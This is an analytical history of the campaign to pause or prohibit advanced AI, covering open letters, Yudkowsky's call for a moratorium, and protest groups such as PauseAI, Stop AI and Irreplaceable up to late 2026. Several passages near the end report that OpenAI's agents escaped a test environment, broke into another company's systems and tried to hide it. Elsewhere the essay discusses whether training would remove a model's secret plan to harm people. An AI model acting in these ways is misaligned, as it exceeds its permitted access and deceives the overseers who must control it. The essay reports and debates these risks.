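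The Future of Life Institute, which now wants to prohibit superintelligence, began by trying to win these researchers over. In January 2015 it brought academics and AI companies together in Puerto Rico. The open letter from the meeting said that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and called for more research on making it robust and beneficial, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Thousands of people signed, including DeepMind's founders, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research.

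Two years later the institute held its second conference, at Asilomar in California, where the 2009 meeting had taken place. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23. These said that developers should avoid a race in which they cut corners on safety, and that systems able to improve themselves should be strictly controlled. None called for a halt, which a fairly small group of developers could have blocked under the 90% threshold.

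This approach made it respectable for AI researchers to discuss catastrophe and brought them money to study how to prevent it. A protest outside DeepMind in 2015 is unlikely to have achieved as much. But the companies' goodwill was valuable mainly because risk advocates might someday need to ask them to stop. To keep that goodwill, advocates avoided asking for anything the companies would have found expensive, and the companies went on building stronger systems.

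Grace objected to the assumption that asking for caution would betray AI researchers. Many of them were worried too, and in her surveys the median researcher gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of causing human extinction. She denied that they had any moral right to endanger everyone else, so she did not see why safety researchers should be the ones to keep quiet. She also thought risk advocates talked about what "we" should do as if nobody else existed. If a campaign would damage Leila's relations with her colleagues, someone outside the laboratories could run it.

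### Grace's case for trying

More broadly, Grace complained that risk advocates applied a double standard. They had spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine and took the difficulty as a reason to work harder, yet they took the difficulty of persuading people not to build a dangerous one as a reason to give up. If Yudkowsky had judged technical safety that way in 2005, she wrote, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

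She suspected that "slowing down AI" made them think only of terrorism, or of a treaty that every country would have to obey. She suggested that researchers could instead agree on experiments they would not do, funders could move their money, governments could restrict the supply of chips, and campaigners could make reckless work shameful. She argued that people already coordinate without treaties. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand, without inspectors, because hardly anyone would benefit from eating it. If building superintelligence really were close to suicide, good information might be much of what is needed to stop people from building it.

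The comparison with eating sand is weaker if the danger is uncertain, because someone might risk building AI for a 90% chance of getting rich, and eating sand offers no such reward. Legg is a difficult case for Grace because he took the danger seriously and built AI anyway. Alexander had also pointed out that other people who worried about safety were running AI companies. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

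Her evidence about the public was encouraging but limited. She had discussed the danger with Uber drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist, and could not remember a stranger finding the idea hard to follow. Surveys suggested that public concern was substantial but not overwhelming. She thought the sceptics who were hardest to persuade were probably intellectuals close to the risk advocates, especially on Twitter.

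Grace published the essay on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She was more cautious than many later campaigners. She said she "could go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term was a good idea, though her tentative guess was yes.

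## The pause letter and the first protest groups, 2023 and 2024

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute publicly asked every AI company to stop training stronger models. The institute had spent eight years winning over AI researchers, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its rivals were hurrying to match it. The institute now said the industry was in an "out-of-control race".

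### Six months without a stronger model

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, and that governments should impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Companies could keep selling existing systems and doing most AI research. They would use the pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts, strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm.

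The pause letter gave a mix of reasons, asking whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, and perhaps end human control of civilisation. Ruth, the illustrator who would reject human-level AI even if it were safe, and Owen, who wants a pause until it is safe, could each have found a reason to sign. But Ruth had already lost her work to existing AI systems, and the letter also promised a long "AI summer" in which everyone would enjoy the benefits of those systems.

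Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became public at the end of March. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The total later passed 31,000. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before the institute was ready and pranksters added other people's names.

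No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, companies kept speeding up and spent vast sums on infrastructure, while governments began to treat AI regulation as more urgent.

*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's reply to critics, suggests why six months was an awkward length for the pause. The institute said that other countries could not catch up in that time, but admitted that the new rules and regulators would take longer to create. The pause was therefore too short for the work it was supposed to allow. The institute hoped that the demand itself would build political will.

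It also believed that the laboratories privately wanted a pause and continued only because they feared their competitors. In that case, each would have stopped if it were sure the others would too, as in Grace's simple games. An open letter could not provide that assurance because it had no inspectors or penalties, so a company that followed it would probably have stopped alone.

### Yudkowsky's call to shut it down

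Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He argued that learning to build one safely could easily take thirty years, and that researchers could not learn from their first failure if it killed them.

He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would close the biggest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would keep lowering the limit, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike, even at some risk of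 nuclear war.

Airstrikes were his answer to the objection he had raised in 2008, that a halt needs everyone's cooperation. In a note added two days after the article, he said that a plan requiring every country to join voluntarily would still be hopeless, but that a coalition of nuclear powers could impose a ban on countries that refused. He did not expect any coalition to do so, and said he had spent twenty years trying to create other options.

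Some readers thought he had proposed nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional strikes, which member countries should carry out even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so that precedent does not cover a target that could retaliate with them.

Risk advocates argued about the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with limited time and money. In the discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one participant said the plan made sense for someone 99% sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%.

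Whether an airstrike would be justified depends on how a nuclear-armed country would respond, and on whether one strike would remove the danger or only delay it. With 8 billion people alive, removing a 20% risk of extinction would save 1.6 billion lives on average. If the strike had a 5% chance of starting a war that killed 5 billion people, it would kill 250 million people on average, and would look worthwhile. If the chance of war were one in three, the strike would kill slightly more people than it saved.

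Other participants worried about credibility. One expected the article to alienate people who cared about safety but still wanted AI to improve the world. Another sent it to four friends outside the movement to see how they would react. One friend found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts enough to favour a drastic slowdown. Another friend wanted safeguards but thought the article overwrought. Four friends are too few to generalise from, but their reactions resemble those Grace had from her Uber drivers. Yudkowsky had felt "a tiny flash of hope" on hearing that outsiders, when they first learned of the danger, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build such an AI.

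### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, but no leader from Meta did.

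All three laboratory heads could sign because the sentence required no action from them and did not mention a pause, a law or even a research budget. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to raise the most severe dangers, and that the centre wanted everyone to know how many experts took them seriously. Leila, the safety worker who stays at her laboratory, could easily have signed, since her employer might well have already done so.

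The statement made it much harder to dismiss fear of extinction as a niche concern of internet forums. It also gave opponents an obvious question to ask, why people who held this fear were still building the technology.

### The quarrel over present harms

The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" threatens society. The paper had argued nearly the opposite, describing language models as systems that string together plausible text without understanding it. It warned about biased training data, energy use and people's readiness to see a mind behind fluent sentences. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

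Within days the paper's authors objected publicly to the letter, partly because they thought it spread hype. Warning that a product might overpower humanity makes the product seem extraordinary, which benefits the company even if nobody acts on the warning. They also argued that imagined future minds distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's writing and pictures to train models, and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed the companies for these harms and wanted regulators to make them disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results. Their view resembles that of Gordon, the critic who thinks there is nothing to halt, but they also proposed regulation.

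The Future of Life Institute replied that the two kinds of concern "are not mutually exclusive". In its answers to critics, it named discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers as serious harms, and pointed out that it had supported the European Union's AI Act. On hype, it said a system could be dangerous whatever people called it. In 2022, for example, researchers had shown that a model meant for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also said society had to deal with both immediate and future dangers.

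The charge that the warnings were advertising fits the extinction statement better than the letter. Altman could sign the statement without giving anything up, and it made his product sound important. The pause proposed in the letter would have stopped him from training the next model, so it would have been a poor way to promote his company. A claim can also help to sell something and still be true, so the charge doesn't show that the warning is false. Hinton had left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers.

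The complaint about distraction is harder to answer because, although a person can believe in both dangers, newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Still, several of the letter's requests, including independent audits, liability and labels for synthetic media, would also have helped with present harms. The improvement in AI since 2023 has weakened the argument that there is no powerful machine to fear, but it has not addressed the harms to workers and artists.

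The dispute made it harder to build a movement. Bender and Gebru were talking about the harms that mattered most to people like Ruth's colleagues, and they regarded the best-known campaign for a pause as part of the problem. The argument continues in Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026), where Matilda da Rui of PauseAI answers critics who accuse the group of adding to the hype. She points to the use of AI in defence, where a malfunction could be catastrophic, and fears that people who lose their economic role may also lose their political influence.

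### PauseAI in Brussels

Joep Meindertsma, a 31-year-old engineer in Utrecht, put his job on hold in 2023 because he could no longer ignore the danger of AI, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. He founded PauseAI that May. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the open letter inspired the group's name and that the Future of Life Institute later became its largest funder.

The group held its first protest on 23 May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI (2023) explained in its announcement that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing other companies to build the most powerful systems. In its press release, the group asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. It said half of AI researchers saw at least that much risk of superhuman AI ending humanity. Ten per cent was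 the top of the range that Grace had reported for the median researcher.

PauseAI also argued in the press release that governments had to impose the pause, because no company would stop voluntarily and lose ground to its competitors. It said no government wanted to go first either, so it asked for a summit at which governments could agree to stop together. Its fuller proposal is a treaty creating an international agency, similar to the nuclear inspectorate, to approve large training runs.

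PauseAI wanted much the same thing as the institute, but it asked people to protest in the street rather than sign a letter. Its volunteers were soon doing so in London, Melbourne and The Hague. In July 2023 they urged the United Nations Security Council to halt the largest training runs, although they had to cancel the protest they had planned outside UN headquarters.

### The 2023 debate over a pause

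In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on whether anyone should campaign for a pause. Holly Elmore, a biologist who had helped lead the effective altruism movement for a decade, argued for making the case to the public.

Elmore observed that risk advocates had relied almost entirely on what campaigners call the inside game, working quietly with companies and officials. She argued that the outside game of public pressure could complement this work, and that a few new campaigners might achieve a lot because hardly anyone was doing it. She granted that some of the field's reservations about advocacy were reasonable. She wanted an indefinite global pause, and her simplest reason, given on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, was that "we don't know what we're doing". She also thought "pause" was a good message to campaign on.

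Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, had argued that even well-meaning executives at AI companies could not resist their shareholders without public pressure.

One participant objected that public pressure would make laboratories spend their effort on appearances instead of on doing good. This person preferred a conditional pause, which would start only when tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities. Pressure can produce empty gestures, but the objection depends on the laboratories otherwise spending that effort well, and in the six months since the letter they had shown little sign of stopping voluntarily.

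Elmore recalls in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that because of her campaigning she had to leave her job at a research organisation and eventually gave up a community she had loved. She went on to run PauseAI's separate American organisation.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would increase the danger, and she described three main ways this could happen.

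Belrose argued first that a pause would stop safety researchers from working on stronger systems. Engineers seldom get a complicated thing right at the first attempt, so they build it, watch it fail and correct it. During a pause, researchers could work only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already control fairly well. Her evidence was the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and wrote theory instead. Yudkowsky's institute has since admitted that its efforts failed.

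That comparison is weaker than it looks. Researchers before 2020 had nothing like GPT-4, but researchers during a pause could have studied GPT-4, and nobody understood how it worked. That would have given them plenty to do for six months, and probably for several years. Her point is much stronger for a pause lasting decades.

The second danger was stored-up computing power, which researchers call a hardware overhang. The proposed pause would have stopped companies from training bigger models but not from designing better chips. Belrose estimated that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, the same sum could buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the pause ended suddenly, AI might improve too quickly for anyone to find and fix its faults.

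On her figures, a pause of *t* years multiplies affordable computing power by 2^(*t*/2.5), so the six-month pause in the letter would increase it by about 15%. The true increase would be larger, because companies could also buy more chips while they waited, but the argument mainly counts against long pauses. Opponents of human-level AI can answer it by calling for restrictions on chips too, as Yudkowsky did when he proposed a falling limit on computing power. PauseAI has since moved in that direction, protesting in Amsterdam in December 2025 to urge ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, to stop supplying developers of superintelligence.

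The third danger Belrose described was that development would move elsewhere. If only Western countries paused, their least cautious researchers would join laboratories in other countries, perhaps working remotely, and other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. Secret laboratories might rent computers abroad.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky, agreed that a pause had to be international. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, supported one based on an agreement among countries and international corporations. Belrose thought such an agreement very unlikely, because each country could gain so much by staying out or cheating. In an exchange under her essay, someone defended a temporary pause as a step towards stronger international rules. She replied that calling it a step did not guarantee that anything would follow, and asked whether a pause with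 nothing after it would be worse than no pause. For a pause in one country, the answer depends on how long the country waits and how far ahead it was when it stopped.

She also opposed an effective global pause, because enforcing it might require a world authority so powerful that it could become a permanent tyranny. She cited a warning by another participant, Matthew Barnett, that a pause could become indefinite. Some past moratoriums ended quickly, including the one scientists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms. Others became law, an outcome Ruth would welcome and Owen would consider a disaster.

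Much of the disagreement was about how hard it is to control a machine. Belrose, an optimist, argued that developers can read and change every connection in an artificial network, which no parent can do with a child's brain. She also argued that training would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan doesn't improve the model's score. Yudkowsky called the connections "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Developers can read the numbers without knowing what they mean. Training also corrects only faults that affect the score, so it might not remove a plan that made no difference until later.

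Belrose began her essay by asking readers to accept that the burden of proof lay with anyone who wanted a moratorium, since governments do not pause most new technologies. A reader of the essay on LessWrong answered that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, so anyone who thought AI had a significant chance of causing one had already met most of that burden. That is a persuasive reason to consider a pause, but it doesn't show that a pause would make catastrophe less likely, which Belrose denied.

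### Stop AI at OpenAI's doors

PauseAI requires its protesters to obey the law, but two of its early activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break it. According to Morgan (2026), they had met through PauseAI and found that they agreed about civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces the group to an informal "No AGI" hashtag.

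The two groups also had different goals, with PauseAI wanting a pause and Stop AI a permanent international ban. A group that hopes to persuade legislators has reason to look respectable, whereas Stop AI took its methods from environmental groups such as Extinction Rebellion, which try to make an issue impossible to ignore.

Reichstadter had already spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Stop AI's members blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and chained doors shut. After arrests at OpenAI in February 2025, the group looked forward to telling a jury of ordinary people about the threat of extinction. An investigator for its defence served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage. Both founders had left the group by the end of 2025.

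Stop AI says on its website that non-violent movements can succeed quickly when a large enough group cooperates. Neither Stop AI nor PauseAI had a large group in these two years. PauseAI's supporters announced an October 2023 protest in six countries under the title *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. In May 2024 they protested in thirteen countries, a week before the second international summit on AI. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) reported about 20 people at the London protest.

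At this protest, at least, people raised present harms and the risk of extinction together. Tara Steele, a freelance writer who had lost much of her work since ChatGPT appeared, told TIME that this made her sad, but that she had come mainly because she feared what stronger systems might do. Another speaker said that companies that mistreated workers and took other people's work could not be trusted with anything more dangerous.

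In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the kind of meeting the protesters had asked for, and PauseAI demonstrated outside. Nobody has shown that the protests helped bring about the summit, and the governments there did not agree to a pause. By the end of 2024 several companies were selling models stronger than GPT-4.

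## From protest groups to a coalition, 2025 and 2026

PauseAI and Stop AI began 2025 with small crowds and few allies outside risk advocacy. Over the next two years, a nurses' union, climate campaigners, conservative broadcasters and people fighting data centres near their homes joined the opposition to advanced AI. Most joined for their own reasons, and only some shared PauseAI's goals.

### A book, hunger strikes and a proposed prohibition

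In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which made the case for a worldwide ban to readers outside LessWrong. They argue that companies train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can choose exactly what a system will want. They think a superintelligence would probably want something that didn't require people, and would be able to get it. Yudkowsky had said much of this before, but the book gave campaigners an occasion to meet, and PauseAI's British branch held a launch party for it.

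The same month Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that lasted about a month. In London the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi and another man refused food outside Google DeepMind for shorter periods. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop if the other leading companies did. According to PauseAI (2026), Hassabis had said by the following February that he would support a pause in principle, but nobody has shown that the hunger strike influenced him.

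Stop the AI Race, which marched in San Francisco, similarly demanded that every laboratory head promise to pause if every other major laboratory in the world credibly did the same. Sloan joined the march largely because he admired this demand, which he thought the companies could conceivably meet. It fits Grace's games, in which each player does best by copying the other, because a laboratory would have to pause only if all the others did. But the promise would be easy to escape, since a single refusal would release all the other laboratories, and a head who wanted to carry on could say that a rival's pause was not credible.

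On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which could be lifted only with both broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The institute did not say how broad the consensus must be, how to measure buy-in, or whether one country's public could decide for the rest.

The signatories were much more varied than those of the 2023 pause letter, who came mostly from technology and universities. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI. They could agree on the sentence because it gives no reason for the prohibition, so each could support it for different reasons.

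### The London march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and several other groups marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. They asked the heads of the AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules.

PauseAI's main partner was Pull the Plug, a group only a few months old. Its two founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor. Pull the Plug campaigns against the harm that AI is already doing. It wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Lurken said there were "good points on both sides" of the old quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about present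 harms, and that the two sides had to come together to achieve anything.

The marchers were as mixed as the organisers. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI was copying their work and replacing them, and one had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. A computing graduate doubted that present models could cause a catastrophe but worried about later ones. He said he was no Luddite but "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity". Many people mentioned data centres and water.

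PauseAI counted more than 300 marchers. Transformer's reporter estimated 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), a mocking article in *The Spectator* about what was apparently the same event, reported 100 activists at the warm-up rally. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands", but no other figure comes near that. About 300 is the most believable number, which is still far more than the few dozen people who came to PauseAI's London protest the previous summer.

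### Irreplaceable and the October walkout

Irreplaceable, the American group behind the slogan "Freeze AI Now", started in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Unlike most people at PauseAI, they had run large campaigns before.

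In 2026 Irreplaceable plans to bring in millions of people who are already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children. In 2027 it plans to bring together unions, consumer groups, child-safety groups and churches to agree on a federal programme. In 2028, an election year, it intends to ask every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". In 2029 it intends to press a new president and Congress to pass a law within a hundred days. It expects binding rules by 1 January 2030, including a legal barrier to AI that endangers humanity.

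This timetable is sensible for winning a labour law but too slow for people who expect superintelligence within a year or two, because the restrictions would take effect after it had been built. Owen wants a pause until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe. For that pause to come in time, either his forecast would have to be wrong or the campaign would have to win early.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and executives began to call for a slowdown. Foot (2026) reported in a local newspaper article, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that PauseAI's British branch gained tens of thousands of sign-ups within days. The branch's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, had turned up to its first protest in 2023.

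Irreplaceable called a national walkout for 20 October, with 18 partner organisations. They included National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate groups Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, and the consumer group Public Citizen. Only a few partners, such as Stop the AI Race, came from risk advocacy. Even so, Irreplaceable opened its appeal with quotations from AI company staff who feared that AI would kill everyone, then turned to stolen work, lost jobs and the climate. It also compared the walkout to the nuclear freeze rally of 1982, which drew a million people to Central Park in New York.

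The comparison was optimistic. KQED reported rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If that was typical, about 1,200 people took part nationally. Turnout in San Francisco may have been unusually low, and a weekday walkout is harder to join than a weekend march.

### Two marches on the same route

On 21 November PauseAI led a march from the BBC's headquarters in central London to Downing Street. Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at around 1,000 and reports that PauseAI called the march its largest rally. Mills does not say who counted, but the figure probably came from the organisers. Reporters who covered the march for Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news agency, wrote only of "hundreds", in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha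 sert düzenlemeler istedi* and in a longer Albanian report, *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. The reports are consistent if about 900 people marched, but "hundreds" could also describe a crowd of 300.

The marchers in Anadolu Agency's longer report talked almost entirely about extinction. Chris, 33, admitted it sounded like science fiction. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people could do it safely, and he called cybersecurity an important but separate problem. Alastair, 60, described a mad race that nobody would win.

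Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a different march along the same route, behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills and Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) both reported a crowd of hundreds. In its call to march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug complained of misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and damage to the environment, but did not mention extinction. Marchers could sign up for a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student section.

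Thirty-five people had come by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks plans a huge data centre and battery store near Great Torrington. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, told Socialist Worker that the site would need billions of litres of water in a very dry year. XLinks says its cooling system will not drain local supplies. A speaker from east London opposed another data centre, on an old brewery site, because the borough needs housing.

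PauseAI and Pull the Plug held a joint march in February. By the end of the year each could fill a street on its own, and their separate marches were different enough that an onlooker might not have guessed they belonged to the same movement.

### PauseAI's money, staff and growth

PauseAI has little money for an organisation that hopes to change the policy of every major government. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a public appeal for funds made in 2026 by its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, put its total resources since 2023 at less than $600,000. That is about $200,000 a year for groups in more than 15 countries, not counting the separate American organisation. Da Rui and Fournes expected the money to run out in October 2026. The international body had been paying all the costs of the British branch, about £100,000 a year.

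Until 2026 about twenty people shared the leadership of PauseAI, and different ones came to each meeting. Da Rui and Maxime Fournes describe a change to a small paid team. Fournes is chief executive, directors for organising and communications work with the national groups, and Joep Meindertsma, the founder, sits on the board. National groups run their own campaigns but must follow a common charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. This partly protects PauseAI from a local group that drifts towards another cause or violence.

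Miller has said that attendance at the British protests doubles roughly every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, attendance after *t* months would be

300 × 2^(*t*/7).

Nine months later, in November, the formula gives about 730. Counting from February, reaching a million takes nearly twelve doublings, or 82 months, which puts it at the end of 2032.

The November march is a poor test of the rule because reports of its size differ so much. The table shows what three possible turnouts would imply if 300 people marched in February and growth continued at the same rate.

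| Turnout on 21 November | Time to double | A million marchers by |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21 months | 2046 |
| 500 | 12 months | 2037 |
| 1,000 | 5 months | 2031 |

The starting figure is doubtful too. Miller says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug each brought about half of the February crowd, so perhaps 150 people came through PauseAI. About 20 had attended its London protest in May 2024, and growth from 20 to 150 over 21 months means doubling about every seven months. But with so few protests, the growth rate depends on which ones are included. PauseAI has grown quickly, though it is unclear whether it can keep doubling, because small groups often grow fast until they have recruited most of the people who were easy to reach.

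People who join the protests are mostly friends of those already there. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* found that, despite the leaflets, virtually everyone at the protest knew someone else who was going. Da Rui and Fournes cite better evidence from the sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied volunteers for Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before.

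Sign-ups are a poor guide to turnout. If 20,000 people joined PauseAI's British campaign in September, the minimum for "tens of thousands", even a crowd of 1,000 in November would equal only 5% of sign-ups.

Even steady doubling would be too slow for Chris, who thinks superintelligence may be a year or two away. PauseAI hopes for what the writers Mark and Paul Engler call a "moment of the whirlwind", when a shocking event suddenly brings in huge numbers of people. Miller has imagined a million people marching on Westminster after an AI disaster that falls short of extinction. An organisation with trained volunteers could make better use of such a moment than one starting from nothing. But needing a disaster is uncomfortable for a safety campaign, and governments might respond to one with a narrow law against whatever had gone wrong.

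### What a pause would give each group

Irreplaceable lists most of the complaints of people in the coalition. A pause in training stronger models would address some of these complaints much better than others.

| Complaint | What would deal with it | What a pause would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI is taking people's jobs | Limits on its use, compensation, licence fees | Prevent losses to stronger models, but not to present ones |
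| Chatbots harm children | Age limits, product rules, liability | Very little, since existing chatbots would stay on sale |
| Data centres raise electricity bills | Making companies pay for the power they need | Perhaps reduce demand, if companies also built less |
| A data centre threatens local water or land | Refusing permission for that site | Nothing directly |
| Superintelligence could kill everyone | A worldwide halt until developers can show it is safe | What the campaigners ask for, if it lasts long enough |

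The rows on electricity and land are less certain than they look, because companies build data centres both to train new models and to run existing ones. After a pause, they could use the machines freed from training to serve more customers, and the farmer in Devon might see no difference. But companies are doing much of the current construction because they expect stronger models, and investors might lose interest if nobody could train them.

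Winning on data centres would not help Owen much either. If XLinks abandoned its plans, Great Torrington would have won completely, but the company's customers could rent computers elsewhere. A refusal would slow AI only if enough other places refused too. The Yorkshire croppers had the same problem when they cleared shearing frames from the small workshops but the big mills kept running.

A freeze would be no better than a pause for most of these people, because both would leave current models in use. For example, an illustrator who has already lost her work to a model would not benefit if the company stopped improving it.

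### A broad alliance or a narrow one

The best argument for a broad alliance is that politicians care more about how many voters are angry than about why. Da Rui and Fournes write that at a conference they held in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. A nurses' union already has members in many constituencies and staff who know how to get them to a meeting, while PauseAI would need years to build anything similar.

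Present harms are also easier to see. Da Rui and Fournes note that movements usually grow larger when people defend their own interests than when they act for others, such as future generations. People sometimes voice both kinds of worry together. When a Pull the Plug protester interrupted a design company's event in London in September, she complained about both a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years and data centres pushing two-thirds of the country into drought, according to Anadolu Agency's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*.

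Some on the left still think that talk of extinction only helps AI companies. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Phillips (2026) told them to stop dismissing it. He points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment that summer, broken into another AI company's systems and tried to hide what they had done. He wants to counter such dangers through both unions and government regulation, without treating whistleblowers as salesmen or construction workers as traitors.

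Some people worry that the extinction message gets lost when groups with other complaints about AI join in. One man who went on the February march because of extinction wrote afterwards that it had mostly been about bad billionaires, and that he might regret having added to the numbers. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand", and they want PauseAI to keep its distance from general hostility to AI, partly because they fear it will be seen as Luddite or associated with violence. That distance is hard to keep, because the people in Pull the Plug are angry about AI in general and supplied half of PauseAI's largest crowd up to that time.

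Many campaigners against present harms have the opposite fear, that attention to extinction will crowd out everything else. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the effects of automated decisions, says in its *Position Paper* that it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention while powerful systems already need rules. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, is more scornful. She imagines a government that ignores aviation engineers and spends its money on people who study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones. The analogy works against anyone who ignores ordinary safety engineering, but it fits AI itself less well, because no dog has shown signs of growing thumbs, whereas OpenAI's agents did get out of their test environment.

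Dilution matters most when somebody offers a settlement. Irreplaceable's programme for 2029 would protect workers and draw "a hard line against catastrophic risk". AI companies could accept rules on children, electricity and layoffs and still be very profitable, but the hard line might stop them building their next product. If Congress offered worker protections without the hard line, a union leader whose members were losing their jobs that year would have good reason to accept, and calling that a betrayal would be unfair.

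Opponents who care mainly about extinction therefore have reason to march with the others but keep their own organisation that can refuse such a deal. PauseAI has more or less done this, and as a result it will probably remain much smaller than a merged movement would be.

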